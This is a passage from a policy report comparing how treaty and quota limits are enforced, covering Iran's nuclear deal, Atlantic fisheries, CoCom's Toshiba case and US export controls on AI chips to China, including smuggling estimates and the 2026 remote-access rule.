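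The United States stopped carrying out the deal first, but American officials denied that this was a breach because they regarded the deal as a political commitment that a president could abandon, not a signed treaty. They also argued that Iran had lied about its past weapons work and that the limits would expire too soon. These may be reasons to want a different deal, but they are not evidence that Iran had exceeded the limits of this one.

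Iran relied on the text of the nuclear deal to justify its steps. Under paragraph 26, Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 gives a similar right to a participant whose complaint the dispute procedure fails to resolve. Iran called its steps "remedial measures" and said it would reverse them once the other participants met their commitments.

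Britain, France and Germany replied in January 2020 that Iran had never properly triggered the dispute procedure and had no legal grounds to reduce its compliance. They had lifted their own sanctions and opposed the American withdrawal. Iran answered that legal permission to trade was worth little when European firms were too afraid of American penalties to use it. The Europeans' special payment channel, INSTEX, completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

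The same dispute affected snapback. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger it, but almost all the other Council members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had also lost the right, by failing to deliver the promised benefits. This argument was weaker because the Europeans had never left the deal, but it gave Russia and China a reason to reject the restored sanctions.

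### Why the early steps went unanswered

The breaches were open, but the available penalty was out of proportion to any single step. No one was going to end the nuclear deal over 2.2 kg of excess uranium, and Norway was not going to close its ports to British boats over a few percentage points of the mackerel quota. The United States had also weakened the threat against Iran by restoring its own sanctions first, so Iran had already lost most of the trade that a return of UN sanctions could have threatened.

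Each step changed what the parties negotiated over next. Soon after talks on reviving the nuclear deal began in April 2021, Iran had uranium enriched to 60 percent and hundreds of advanced centrifuges to bargain with. In the mackerel talks, Iceland had caught less than 1 percent of the total in 2006, and the 2025 deal gave it 12.5 percent before exchanges with the other parties. Some of that increase reflects where the fish now swim, but years of large catches also made Iceland's claim harder to refuse, and they did Iceland little harm while the talks continued. This resembles the earlier baseline-reset calculation, except that here the parties argue openly over each reset.

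Both Iran and the fishing states could offer to undo their breaches in exchange for something they wanted. Such an offer makes a breach look less threatening and gives the other side a reason to wait for a deal instead of imposing a penalty. It also gives the violator a reason to build up more to trade away. But these breaches can only be partly undone. Iran can ship uranium abroad, as it did with more than 11 tonnes in December 2015, but it keeps its experience with advanced centrifuges. Lowering next year's mackerel quota doesn't restore the fish already caught, so those taken in 2023 won't be there to spawn in 2026.

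### Can a partial breach preserve an agreement?

There is a good case that it can, because a partial breach supplies the smaller penalty that many agreements lack. International law allows something similar, called *countermeasures*. A state injured by another's unlawful act may suspend some of its own duties to make the other comply. The response must be proportionate, aimed at the state responsible and, as far as possible, reversible.

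Under trade law, a state can retaliate against a breach without ending the agreement. In 1999 World Trade Organization arbitrators ruled that the United States could impose duties on $191.4 million a year of European trade because the EU's banana import rules still broke its obligations. The two sides settled in 2001, and the wider trade agreement survived. But the United States had a ruling that the EU was at fault and a limit on how far it could retaliate, while Iran and the fishing states had neither.

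Iran's steps in 2019 fit the idea of a remedy reasonably well. Iran had waited a year after the United States left the deal, it gave notice, and inspectors could check what it did. The steps also pressed the Europeans to find ways around the American sanctions, and they kept the deal formally alive long enough for a new American president to reopen talks. But they mainly harmed the wrong parties, because the remaining participants lost the limits they were still trying to preserve.

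The defence was much weaker by 2021. No civilian project in Iran needed hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and restricting inspections made a promise to reverse course harder to trust. The talks came close to an agreement in 2022 but failed, and Iran never regained the sanctions relief it wanted. Iceland gained more from its mackerel quotas. Its gradual breaches won it a larger share of the catch, but the stock was shrinking and the breaches did little to protect the limit.

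## Export controls: CoCom and AI chips

Under export controls, one group of states decides what another group may not buy. Iran had accepted the limits that it later exceeded, but the Soviet Union never agreed to CoCom's embargo, and China never agreed to the American controls on AI chips. The buyer therefore reports nothing, admits no inspectors and has no promise to break. Still, the chip controls come closer than any other restriction to a limit on AI development, because they cover the hardware that would be counted under such a limit.

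### CoCom's lists and exceptions

CoCom began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it included goods that civilian firms wanted to sell, such as computers and machine tools. Each government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders, and CoCom itself could not punish anyone.

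Every member had to agree to change a list or approve an exception, so in theory a single objection could stop a sale. But a government that blocked an ally's contract could expect the ally to block one of its own, so most requests went through. By the late 1970s members were submitting more than a thousand requests a year and refusing very few. The United States submitted the most. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States refused to agree to exceptions for the Soviet Union for about ten years.

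The unanimity rule also couldn't stop a member from abandoning a restriction it no longer believed in. During the Korean War, the allies began to embargo more goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain came to think this was pointless, since China could get the goods through the Soviet Union. In 1957, after failing to persuade the United States, Britain announced that it would treat China and the Soviet Union alike, and most of the other members followed.

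CoCom disbanded on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, leaves each government to decide for itself what to license.

### The propeller machines

In October 1980 the KGB told a Japanese trading company in Moscow that it wanted a machine for making large ships' propellers. The company referred the KGB to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million, with computer controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. CoCom banned the export of machines that could control more than two axes at once, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was selling a simpler model. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard between December 1982 and mid-1983.

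In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company, wrote to CoCom about the sales and named the firms. The detection lag was therefore three years from the first delivery, and there was no attribution lag because the letter identified the firms. But Toshiba Machine denied the allegations, and Japan's trade ministry believed the company. In May 1987, after American pressure and new evidence from Norway, the ministry finally banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. Police arrested two executives the same month.

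By then the time limit for prosecuting the original exports had passed, so the charges covered only later shipments of parts and software. In March 1988 a Tokyo court gave the two executives suspended sentences and fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, or 0.1 percent of the contract's value. The commercial penalties were much heavier. Toshiba's chairman and president had resigned in July 1987, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba and Kongsberg from US government contracts for three years and banned imports from the two subsidiaries involved.

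American officials said the machines had let the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. Estimates of what the United States would have to spend to recover its lead ran to tens of billions of dollars. The four machines probably mattered less than these claims suggest. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before any of the machines arrived. The Soviet Union launched the first of its much quieter Akula class in 1984, so its designers must have settled on the plans years earlier. A spy ring in the US Navy had told the Soviets how easily the Americans could follow their submarines, which gave them a strong reason to make them quieter. Norwegian police also found that other Western firms, including a French one, had sold the Soviet Union comparable equipment in the 1970s.

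The machines most likely let the shipyard make good propellers faster and more consistently. The earlier French sales are more worrying for anyone relying on such a list, because they suggest the embargo had been leaking for about a decade before anyone investigated.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls have leaked in several ways.

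| Gap | Opens | Recognised | Closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower connections (A800, H800) | October 2022 | November 2022 | November 2023 |
| Slower chip with more memory (H20) | October 2023 | December 2023 | April 2025, but reopens in July |
| Smuggling through third countries | October 2022 | 2024 | Still open |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 | October 2023 | November 2026 |

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it calculated about as fast as Nvidia's A100 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By November Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100, followed in the spring. For AI work, both calculated as fast as the originals.

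The Commerce Department later dropped the condition on connections, in a package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as closing loopholes. The package took effect on 17 November 2023, thirteen months after the first rule, but it couldn't recover chips already delivered. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

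Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limit. It calculates at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but has more memory and faster access to it, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The department restricted the H20 sixteen months later, in April 2025. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling study by the research institute Epoch AI.

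None of these sales violated the export controls. Engineers can design products to fit any numerical limit, and these limits covered only part of what makes a chip useful. Sidney Graybeal had feared that precise definitions in the ABM Treaty would allow the same kind of workaround.

### Smuggling through third countries

Smugglers get unmodified AI chips into China by falsifying the destination on the paperwork. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in four American prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company buys the hardware legally, the documents name a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people in these cases, and two have pleaded guilty. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so dealers there can sell them openly.

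Cases range from a college student with six A100s to an alleged scheme at Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

In late 2023, analysts thought the smuggling of AI chips into China was fairly small, though they expected it to grow. In 2024, reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers advertising restricted chips. Epoch AI now estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips into China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

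Epoch AI calculates the total in two ways. One starts with allegations in indictments and newspaper investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The model discounts them because some are unproven, then scales up the rest because much smuggling never comes to light. A rough version of the sum counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of those reported missing at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips. With the smaller cases, that leaves about 190,000. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate reports gives 152,000, which then has to be divided by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

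152,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The total is 190,000 if the share is 80 percent instead of 25, and 1.5 million if it is 10 percent. The full model gives a median of 530,000 and nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from the share, which nobody knows.

The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate for the whole period is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averages the two results, which narrows the range, perhaps too much, because both use some of the same reporting and probably count some of the same chips.

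Other estimates are of a similar size. CNAS (2025), from a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The study's estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its cooling, that is about a million H100s.

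Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain solely by the ordinary reasons trade statistics often disagree, such as goods that pass through a port without counting as exports. Sales at Japan's fish auctions were similarly hard to reconcile with the logbooks.

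It is unclear whether chip smuggling consists mostly of small violations. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine tenths of the computing power in the public allegations, which suggests that a few large schemes dominate. But large schemes are easier for reporters and prosecutors to find, so small deals probably make up a larger share of all smuggled computing power than of the amount publicly alleged.

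The Megaspeed case shows how slowly even a large investigation can move. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China or just somewhere nobody counted, an ambiguity similar to that of a nuclear plant's "material unaccounted for". Department of Justice (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed that June. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still investigating. The department has moved faster in other cases, charging seventeen people in six smuggling investigations since January 2025.

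### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It took the same view in 2014. The advice mattered much more from October 2022, when BIS restricted the hardware but not remote access to it.

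In October 2023 the US government asked for public comments on Chinese firms' renting of chips abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the problem in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law. In August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was still working out how the firms did it. By November, Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thought that smuggled and rented chips probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power.

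The rule that addresses the gap took effect on 19 November 2026, days after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parents in China. (The rule treats a few other countries the same way.) The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is

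12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

With 750 H100s, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than a year. Only data centres networked to work as one count together towards the limit, so ten separate ones could each rent 750 H100s to Chinese customers. Chips split up this way would be of little use for one large training run, in which they must exchange data constantly, but they would be adequate for serving a finished model or running many small experiments.

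The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A dishonest customer could describe other work as a recommendation system. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to know how much the rule will change. The rule also adds a licence requirement to curb smuggling, which covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts American companies that file reports.

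### Rules loosened from within

CoCom's members had to agree before changing a control list, but the United States can change its chip controls alone and has both tightened and loosened them.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued by the previous administration in January. The announcement also cast doubt on a November 2023 requirement for a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that this older requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Nobody has published a figure for the chips shipped in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance let data centres keep using those chips.

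The government also suspended a restriction in a trade with China. The September 2025 rule extended existing controls to companies at least half owned by firms on US restricted lists. After about six weeks, Washington suspended the rule for a year. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

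The largest change was that the United States loosened its limits on the chips themselves. In July 2025 it allowed sales of the H20 again. From 15 January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the H200 case by case, after normally refusing them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. *Regulations and Implications of Selling Nvidia's H200 Chips* cites a CNAS estimate that this cap would permit about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. That is more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

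Permitting exports does not guarantee that the chips will be delivered. Exporters still need licences, and China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed its export. But the comparison suggests that anyone judging whether a limit still works should watch for changes to the rules at least as closely as for smuggling.

### Whether the controls bought time

Supporters of the controls point out that China's own chips are far behind. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States.

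These figures show that China needs foreign chips, but they don't show that restricting chip sales caused the shortage. Huawei's output is low largely because of separate controls on chipmaking machines and a shortage of advanced memory. The machine controls probably did more than the chip restrictions to keep China from making good chips. The restrictions on finished chips made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers while Huawei couldn't fill the gap. A smuggled server can cost one and a half to two times its original price. That must have slowed some projects, though nobody can say by how many months, and better training methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given result.

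Critics reply that the controls sped up the competition they were meant to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to buy Huawei's chips because Nvidia's were better and had better software. Because of the controls, Huawei gained customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, and their money and complaints help it improve. China's decision to restrict the H20 fits this account, since to protect its own industry China gave up computing power it could have had immediately.

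The critics are probably right about the direction of the effect but may overstate its size. China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since at least 2014, so it would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. For now, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the demand it already has, so extra demand helps it less than it will once production grows. The Soviet experience doesn't settle the matter, because Soviet engineers did develop substitutes under CoCom's embargo, but years behind the originals. They built their mainframes by copying IBM's, starting with one smuggled in through Poland.

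An agreement that China had joined would change this incentive. Every chip that Huawei makes is a way around the American controls, but it would count towards China's total under a shared limit on computing power, just as an imported chip would.

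## Which enforcement responses worked

The table below lists the main cases described so far. Its last column gives the detection, attribution and response lags in years, some of which are calculated from approximate dates.

| Case | Start | First sign | Finding published or shared | Main response | Outcome | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 2013 | 2016 | 2018 | Chinese inspections and prosecutions | Emissions back to earlier levels in 2019 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
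| HFC-23 | 2015 | 2018 | 2018–2020 | Requests for more analysis | About 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained | 3–5 / 2–4 / 4 so far |
| Southern bluefin tuna | About 1990 | Early 1990s | 2006 | Japan's quota halved, landings inspected | Stock recovering | 16 / never settled / under 1 |
| SA-5 radar | 1973 | 1973 | 1975 | Private complaint | Signals stopped | 2 / 0 / under 0.1 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | 1983 | 1983 | Refusal to conclude a new arms treaty | Demolition from 1990 | 3 / 0 / 4–7 |
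| Toshiba Machine | 1982 | 1985 | 1985 | Export ban, trials, US sanctions | Soviet shipyard kept the machines | 3 / 0 / 1.4 |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | Mild trade restrictions, then withdrawal | Russia kept the missile | 5 / 0 / 4.6 |
| Mackerel | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | Loss of eco-label, later a port ban aimed at Russia | Stock below the critical level in 2025 | 0 / 0 / 9 |
| Iran's enrichment | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | UN sanctions restored in 2025 | Inspectors lost track of the uranium | 0 / 0 / 6 |

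The attribution lag is zero where the accuser knew from the start who was responsible. The commission never determined who had caught the missing tuna, so the response lag in that case starts at the finding.

The violations involving illegal CFC-11, tuna overcatch and the two Soviet radars were easier to end because the accused government could give them up without losing anything it badly needed. Early detection did not decide how these cases ended. The mackerel and Iranian breaches were public from the first year, yet they went nine and six years, respectively, without a serious penalty.

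### Publicity and domestic policing

Publicity takes less effort than any other response, and it works fairly well on minor failures. The Montreal Protocol has an Implementation Committee of ten member states, which discusses cases of non-compliance and publishes a report after every meeting but can't punish anyone. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, counted 16 cases in which the committee asked a government to explain why it kept failing to report its data. Four governments didn't cooperate. Half of the governments the committee questioned brought their data to the meeting or sent it in shortly before.

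These governments could end their violation by submitting the missing reports. The committee paid much less attention to whether the reported figures were right. In 1995 the data showed five developing countries using too much of the controlled chemicals per person to keep their special treatment. Two of them, Kuwait and Lebanon, corrected their data and dropped back below the threshold. Kuwait said it had made a typographical error. The HFC-23 gap concerns figures that states did report, so the committee's success with missing reports gives little reason to expect that it could close that gap.

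Publicity is more effective when it leads a government to police its own firms, as it did with CFC-11 and Japan's longliners. This works only if the government can blame someone else for the violation. China could blame illegal foam makers, but the Soviet government had built the Krasnoyarsk radar itself. Enforcement also has to come in time to stop the violation, which it didn't in the Toshiba case, and the penalties have to be severe enough to deter. The Zhejiang company that bought 850 tonnes of CFC-11 paid a fine of about 820 yuan per tonne, so its manager's prison sentence was probably the better deterrent.

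Indonesia tried much harsher policing, though mostly against foreign boats. From late 2014 it stopped licensing foreign-built ships, banned transfers of fish at sea and sank hundreds of boats caught fishing illegally. Reniel Cabral and colleagues compared satellite records of ships' positions and lights from before and after the change. They estimated in 2018 that total fishing effort in Indonesian waters had fallen by at least a quarter. Some of the boats may have fished elsewhere instead.

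### Repaying the excess

The European Union makes member states repay overfishing from later quotas. Under its 2009 control regulation, the deduction grows faster than the excess.

| Excess over the quota | Tonnes deducted per excess tonne |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.0 |
| 5–10% | 1.1 |
| 10–20% | 1.2 |
| 20–40% | 1.4 |
| 40–50% | 1.8 |
| Over 50% | 2.0 |

An EU state that lands 1,150 tonnes of fish against a quota of 1,000 loses 180 tonnes from later quotas. Repeat offenders can lose 50% more, while excesses of 100 tonnes or less are deducted tonne for tonne. Spain exceeded a mackerel quota by about 19,600 tonnes in 2010, and the Commission deducted twice that amount from its quotas over several years.

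Whether repayment deters depends on the chance of detection. If that chance is *p* and the state repays *m* tonnes for each excess tonne, it expects to repay *p* × *m*. Overfishing stops paying only when

*p* × *m* > 1

The rule works only if the chance of detection is above 83 percent with a multiplier of 1.2, or above 50 percent with a multiplier of 2. It works when a state reports its own excess, because detection is then certain, but a higher multiplier gives boats that hide their catch another reason to keep hiding it.

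In both fisheries with large hidden catches, countries repaid only the excesses that were reported or discovered. Japan repaid the southern bluefin excesses it reported, while thousands of tonnes a year went unreported. Scottish skippers landed about £63 million worth of undeclared herring and mackerel between 2002 and 2005, when the EU already had an earlier version of its deduction rule. The EU later reduced British quotas to recover the fish, but only after inspectors uncovered the fraud.

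Repayment also deters a government only if it expects next year's quota to be worth having. If it expects the stock to collapse or the agreement to end, it has no reason to fear losing part of that quota.

### Eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna

The eastern Atlantic bluefin was in worse shape than the southern bluefin. More than 25 countries fished for it, many of them with large nets in the Mediterranean, and farms fattened the live fish for the Japanese market. Scientists had advised a limit of about 15,000 tonnes. The quota for 2007 was 29,500 tonnes, and scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000.

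The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted a fifteen-year recovery plan in 2006, then tightened it in stages. ICCAT (2008) lowered the limit to 22,000 tonnes for 2009 and 19,950 for 2010. In November 2009 the members cut the 2010 limit further, to 13,500 tonnes (European Commission 2009). According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mind the Gap* (2011), this was the first quota within the range of scientific advice.

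The threat of a trade ban from outside ICCAT probably helped. In October 2009, Monaco proposed that governments ban all international trade in the fish under CITES, the endangered species convention. ICCAT's members made the deep cut while that proposal was pending. Governments voted the proposal down in March 2010, but later that year ICCAT's members also agreed to suspend the whole fishery if scientists found a serious threat of collapse (ICCAT 2010).

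From 2008, the plan also required catch documents to accompany the fish, as they now must for southern bluefin. ICCAT also shortened the fishing season, put observers on the larger boats and began reviewing each member's compliance. EUbusiness reported that a member could now lose its quota for undeclared overfishing.

The documents did not stop illegal fishing quickly. Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013), in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*, inferred catches from the trade records of 25 countries and estimated that fleets exceeded the quotas by 44 percent between 2005 and 2011. An earlier version of their analysis, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Illegal Bluefin* (2012), estimated the excess at 62 percent for the whole period and 77 percent for 2008 to 2011, after the documents were introduced.

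That sounds as if compliance was getting worse, but the percentage rose mainly because the quotas fell. The quotas averaged about 31,000 tonnes a year in 2005–2007 and 19,000 in 2008–2011. On the earlier version's figures, the excess was between 15,000 and 18,000 tonnes a year in the first period and about 15,000 in the second. Illegal fishing therefore hardly changed, while the total catch fell by more than a quarter because the legal catch shrank. (Some of the tuna sold after 2008 may have come out of frozen storage.)

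The stock recovered anyway, helped by several good years for young fish. ICCAT (2025) set the limit for 2026 to 2028 at 48,403 tonnes a year, nearly four times its lowest level. Fraud continued for a long time, and in 2018 Spanish police and Europol broke up a network that they thought was trading about 2,500 tonnes a year, some of it under false documents. Deep cuts to catch limits can evidently rescue a stock despite substantial cheating, as long as the cheating doesn't grow enough to offset the cuts.

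### Port controls and import bans

The Barents Sea has a clearer before-and-after record. Russian trawlers there caught cod beyond their quotas and passed it to transport ships, which landed it in European ports. From May 2007, ports around the north-east Atlantic refused frozen fish from a foreign ship until its home government had confirmed that the ship had a quota and that the catch counted against it. Scientists' estimates of unreported cod fell from more than 100,000 tonnes in 2005 to about 15,000 tonnes in 2008 and zero in 2009. The decline had begun in 2006, so the port rule was not the only cause, but it let ports turn away fish without having to prove a violation.

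The EU applies a similar idea to whole countries. Since 2010 it has required a catch certificate for most imported wild fish, and it gives a "yellow card" to governments that fail to control their fleets. It can follow this with a "red card", which bans their fish. Sri Lanka lost access in January 2015 and regained it the next year, after putting satellite trackers on its high-seas boats and raising its fines. South Korea and Thailand rewrote their fishing laws after only a yellow card. A yellow card can also hurt trade. The World Bank and Vietnam's seafood exporters estimated that Vietnam's sales to the EU fell by about 12 percent in the two years after its yellow card in 2017, although other things affected those sales too. Changes in fish stocks are much harder to measure than new laws and lost sales.

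An import ban can also work in a dispute over catch shares. In 2013 the Faroe Islands set themselves a herring quota of about 105,000 tonnes, more than three times their old share. The EU banned imports of their herring and mackerel that August, and lifted the ban a year later when the Faroes accepted a limit of 40,000 tonnes. The ban covered only the goods in dispute, was easy to reverse, and left the EU's other agreements with the Faroes in place.

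The best-designed test comes from Chile, which bans the sale of hake every September. The economists Andrés González-Lira and Mushfiq Mobarak randomly varied how inspectors checked market vendors, and sent mystery shoppers to see who was still selling hake. Predictable and very frequent inspections worked less well, because vendors learned how to get around them. A campaign asking customers not to buy hake was almost as cost-effective as the inspections. Street vendors differ greatly from governments, but smugglers of AI chips presumably learn to evade inspections too.

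Trade measures work only when goods pass through a few places where someone can check them, and when sellers can't easily find other buyers. Both are true of fish sold in Japan or the EU. But sellers of banned chips in China can easily find other buyers, because reselling the chips there is legal.

### Conditional aid for Russia and its neighbours

Some governments break a limit because they can't afford to keep it. Russia, whose economy had collapsed, was going to miss the 1996 deadline for developed countries to stop making CFCs. In 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that they might fail to comply, so the other parties knew about the possible violations without having to detect them.

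The Montreal Protocol's own fund pays only for developing countries, so it could not help Russia and several other countries that were violating the treaty. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), another international fund, offered them money, but only if the Implementation Committee approved each country's plan. The committee could not punish countries, but it could now block their funding. It had repeatedly asked Russia for basic data, or even estimates, without success. Russia supplied the data in full when the committee required them before approving Russia's plan. The parties had also threatened to cut off Mauritania's aid to get it to comply, and Victor reports almost immediate results.

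The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* required Russia to report its progress every year. If questions arose about its reports, payments would depend on settling them with the committee. Russia could export the chemicals to former Soviet republics such as Belarus and Ukraine, provided it made sure that nobody re-exported them. The parties had reason to worry about re-export, since smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in the West.

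The parties also overlooked a second breach, the roughly $60 million in contributions that Belarus, Russia and Ukraine together owed to the treaty's fund. The committee did not press for payment, and Victor suggests that doing so might have deterred the three countries from coming forward.

Russia missed the 1996 deadline, as expected, but its use of CFCs fell by 41 percent that year, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The World Bank reports that Russian production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998. The GEF granted Russian users of the chemicals up to $60 million in three instalments. Other donors paid to close the factories, which the head of the UN's environment programme said would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons (edie, *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*). Production ended in December 2000, about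 five years late.

Aid can't explain the whole decline. By 1995, before the GEF had approved its project, Russia's CFC use had already fallen to about 21,000 tonnes, probably because so much of its industry had shut down. Aid mattered most at the end, when the remaining factories still had customers and their owners wanted compensation.

Conditional aid works only if the violator wants the money and donors are willing to withhold it. At the November 2026 meeting that left the HFC-23 gap open, the parties to the ozone treaty agreed on $695 million for its fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They could have tied some of it to better HFC-23 reports, as they once tied aid to basic data, but they did not.

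### Threatening to leave

Threatening to end an agreement deters only a party that still gains from it, so the threat did little to deter Russia over the INF Treaty, or Iran. Withholding something else the violator wanted worked better in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the Faroese herring ban used the same approach on a smaller scale.

### Help or punishment?

Abram and Antonia Chayes, of the managerial school, blamed most violations on vague rules or a lack of means to comply, and thought sanctions too costly and slow to be much use. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought punishment was needed to enforce demanding limits.

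The cases in the table mostly support Downs and colleagues' explanation of why states or firms cheat. The foam makers, Toshiba Machine and the designers of the 9M729 knew they were breaking the rules. Vague rules clearly mattered for HFC-23 and perhaps for the SA-5 radar. A lack of means to comply was the main cause of Russia's CFC production, but not of any of the nine violations.

Punishment and milder responses are more evenly matched at correcting violations. The SA-5 dispute ended after a quiet conversation, with no recorded threat. China and Japan tightened their own policing under pressure, although no foreign penalty was large enough to cancel the gains from cheating. Punishment also didn't always work, since the penalties on Toshiba and Kongsberg didn't get the machines back.

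Victor's account of the ozone committee suggests a compromise in which "soft" methods work better with a "hard" edge. The committee persuaded most governments by questioning them, and had to threaten to withhold money only from the stubborn ones. This approach seems right for failures that are easy to correct. An AI limit would be burdensome to keep, and a state could gain a great deal by breaking it, so the argument of Downs and colleagues applies more strongly there.

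### The violations nobody found

These nine cases can't settle this dispute, partly because they include only violations that somebody noticed. The table omits violations that were too small to detect or that happened in countries with no monitoring station. It also omits violations that a government stopped after being approached privately, unless the record later became public, as it did for the SA-5. The threats that worked best may have prevented any violation, in which case the table omits them too.

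A fall in detected violations doesn't show that enforcement worked, because violators may have become better at hiding. Suppose a treaty is violated 40 times a year and inspectors find 10 of the violations. The parties introduce a heavy fine, and the next year inspectors find only 5. The fine may have halved the number of violations, or there may still be 40, with each half as likely to be found. An independent measurement, such as the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, can help distinguish these cases because it also reflects hidden production.

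Governments also choose whom to punish. They are more likely to use strong penalties when milder ones have failed, which makes strong penalties look less effective than they are. But they also prefer targets that can't retaliate, which makes strong penalties look more effective. The EU could shut out Sri Lankan fish with little harm to itself, so its success there is weak evidence of what would happen if it tried the same with China.

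### Trade penalties in an AI agreement

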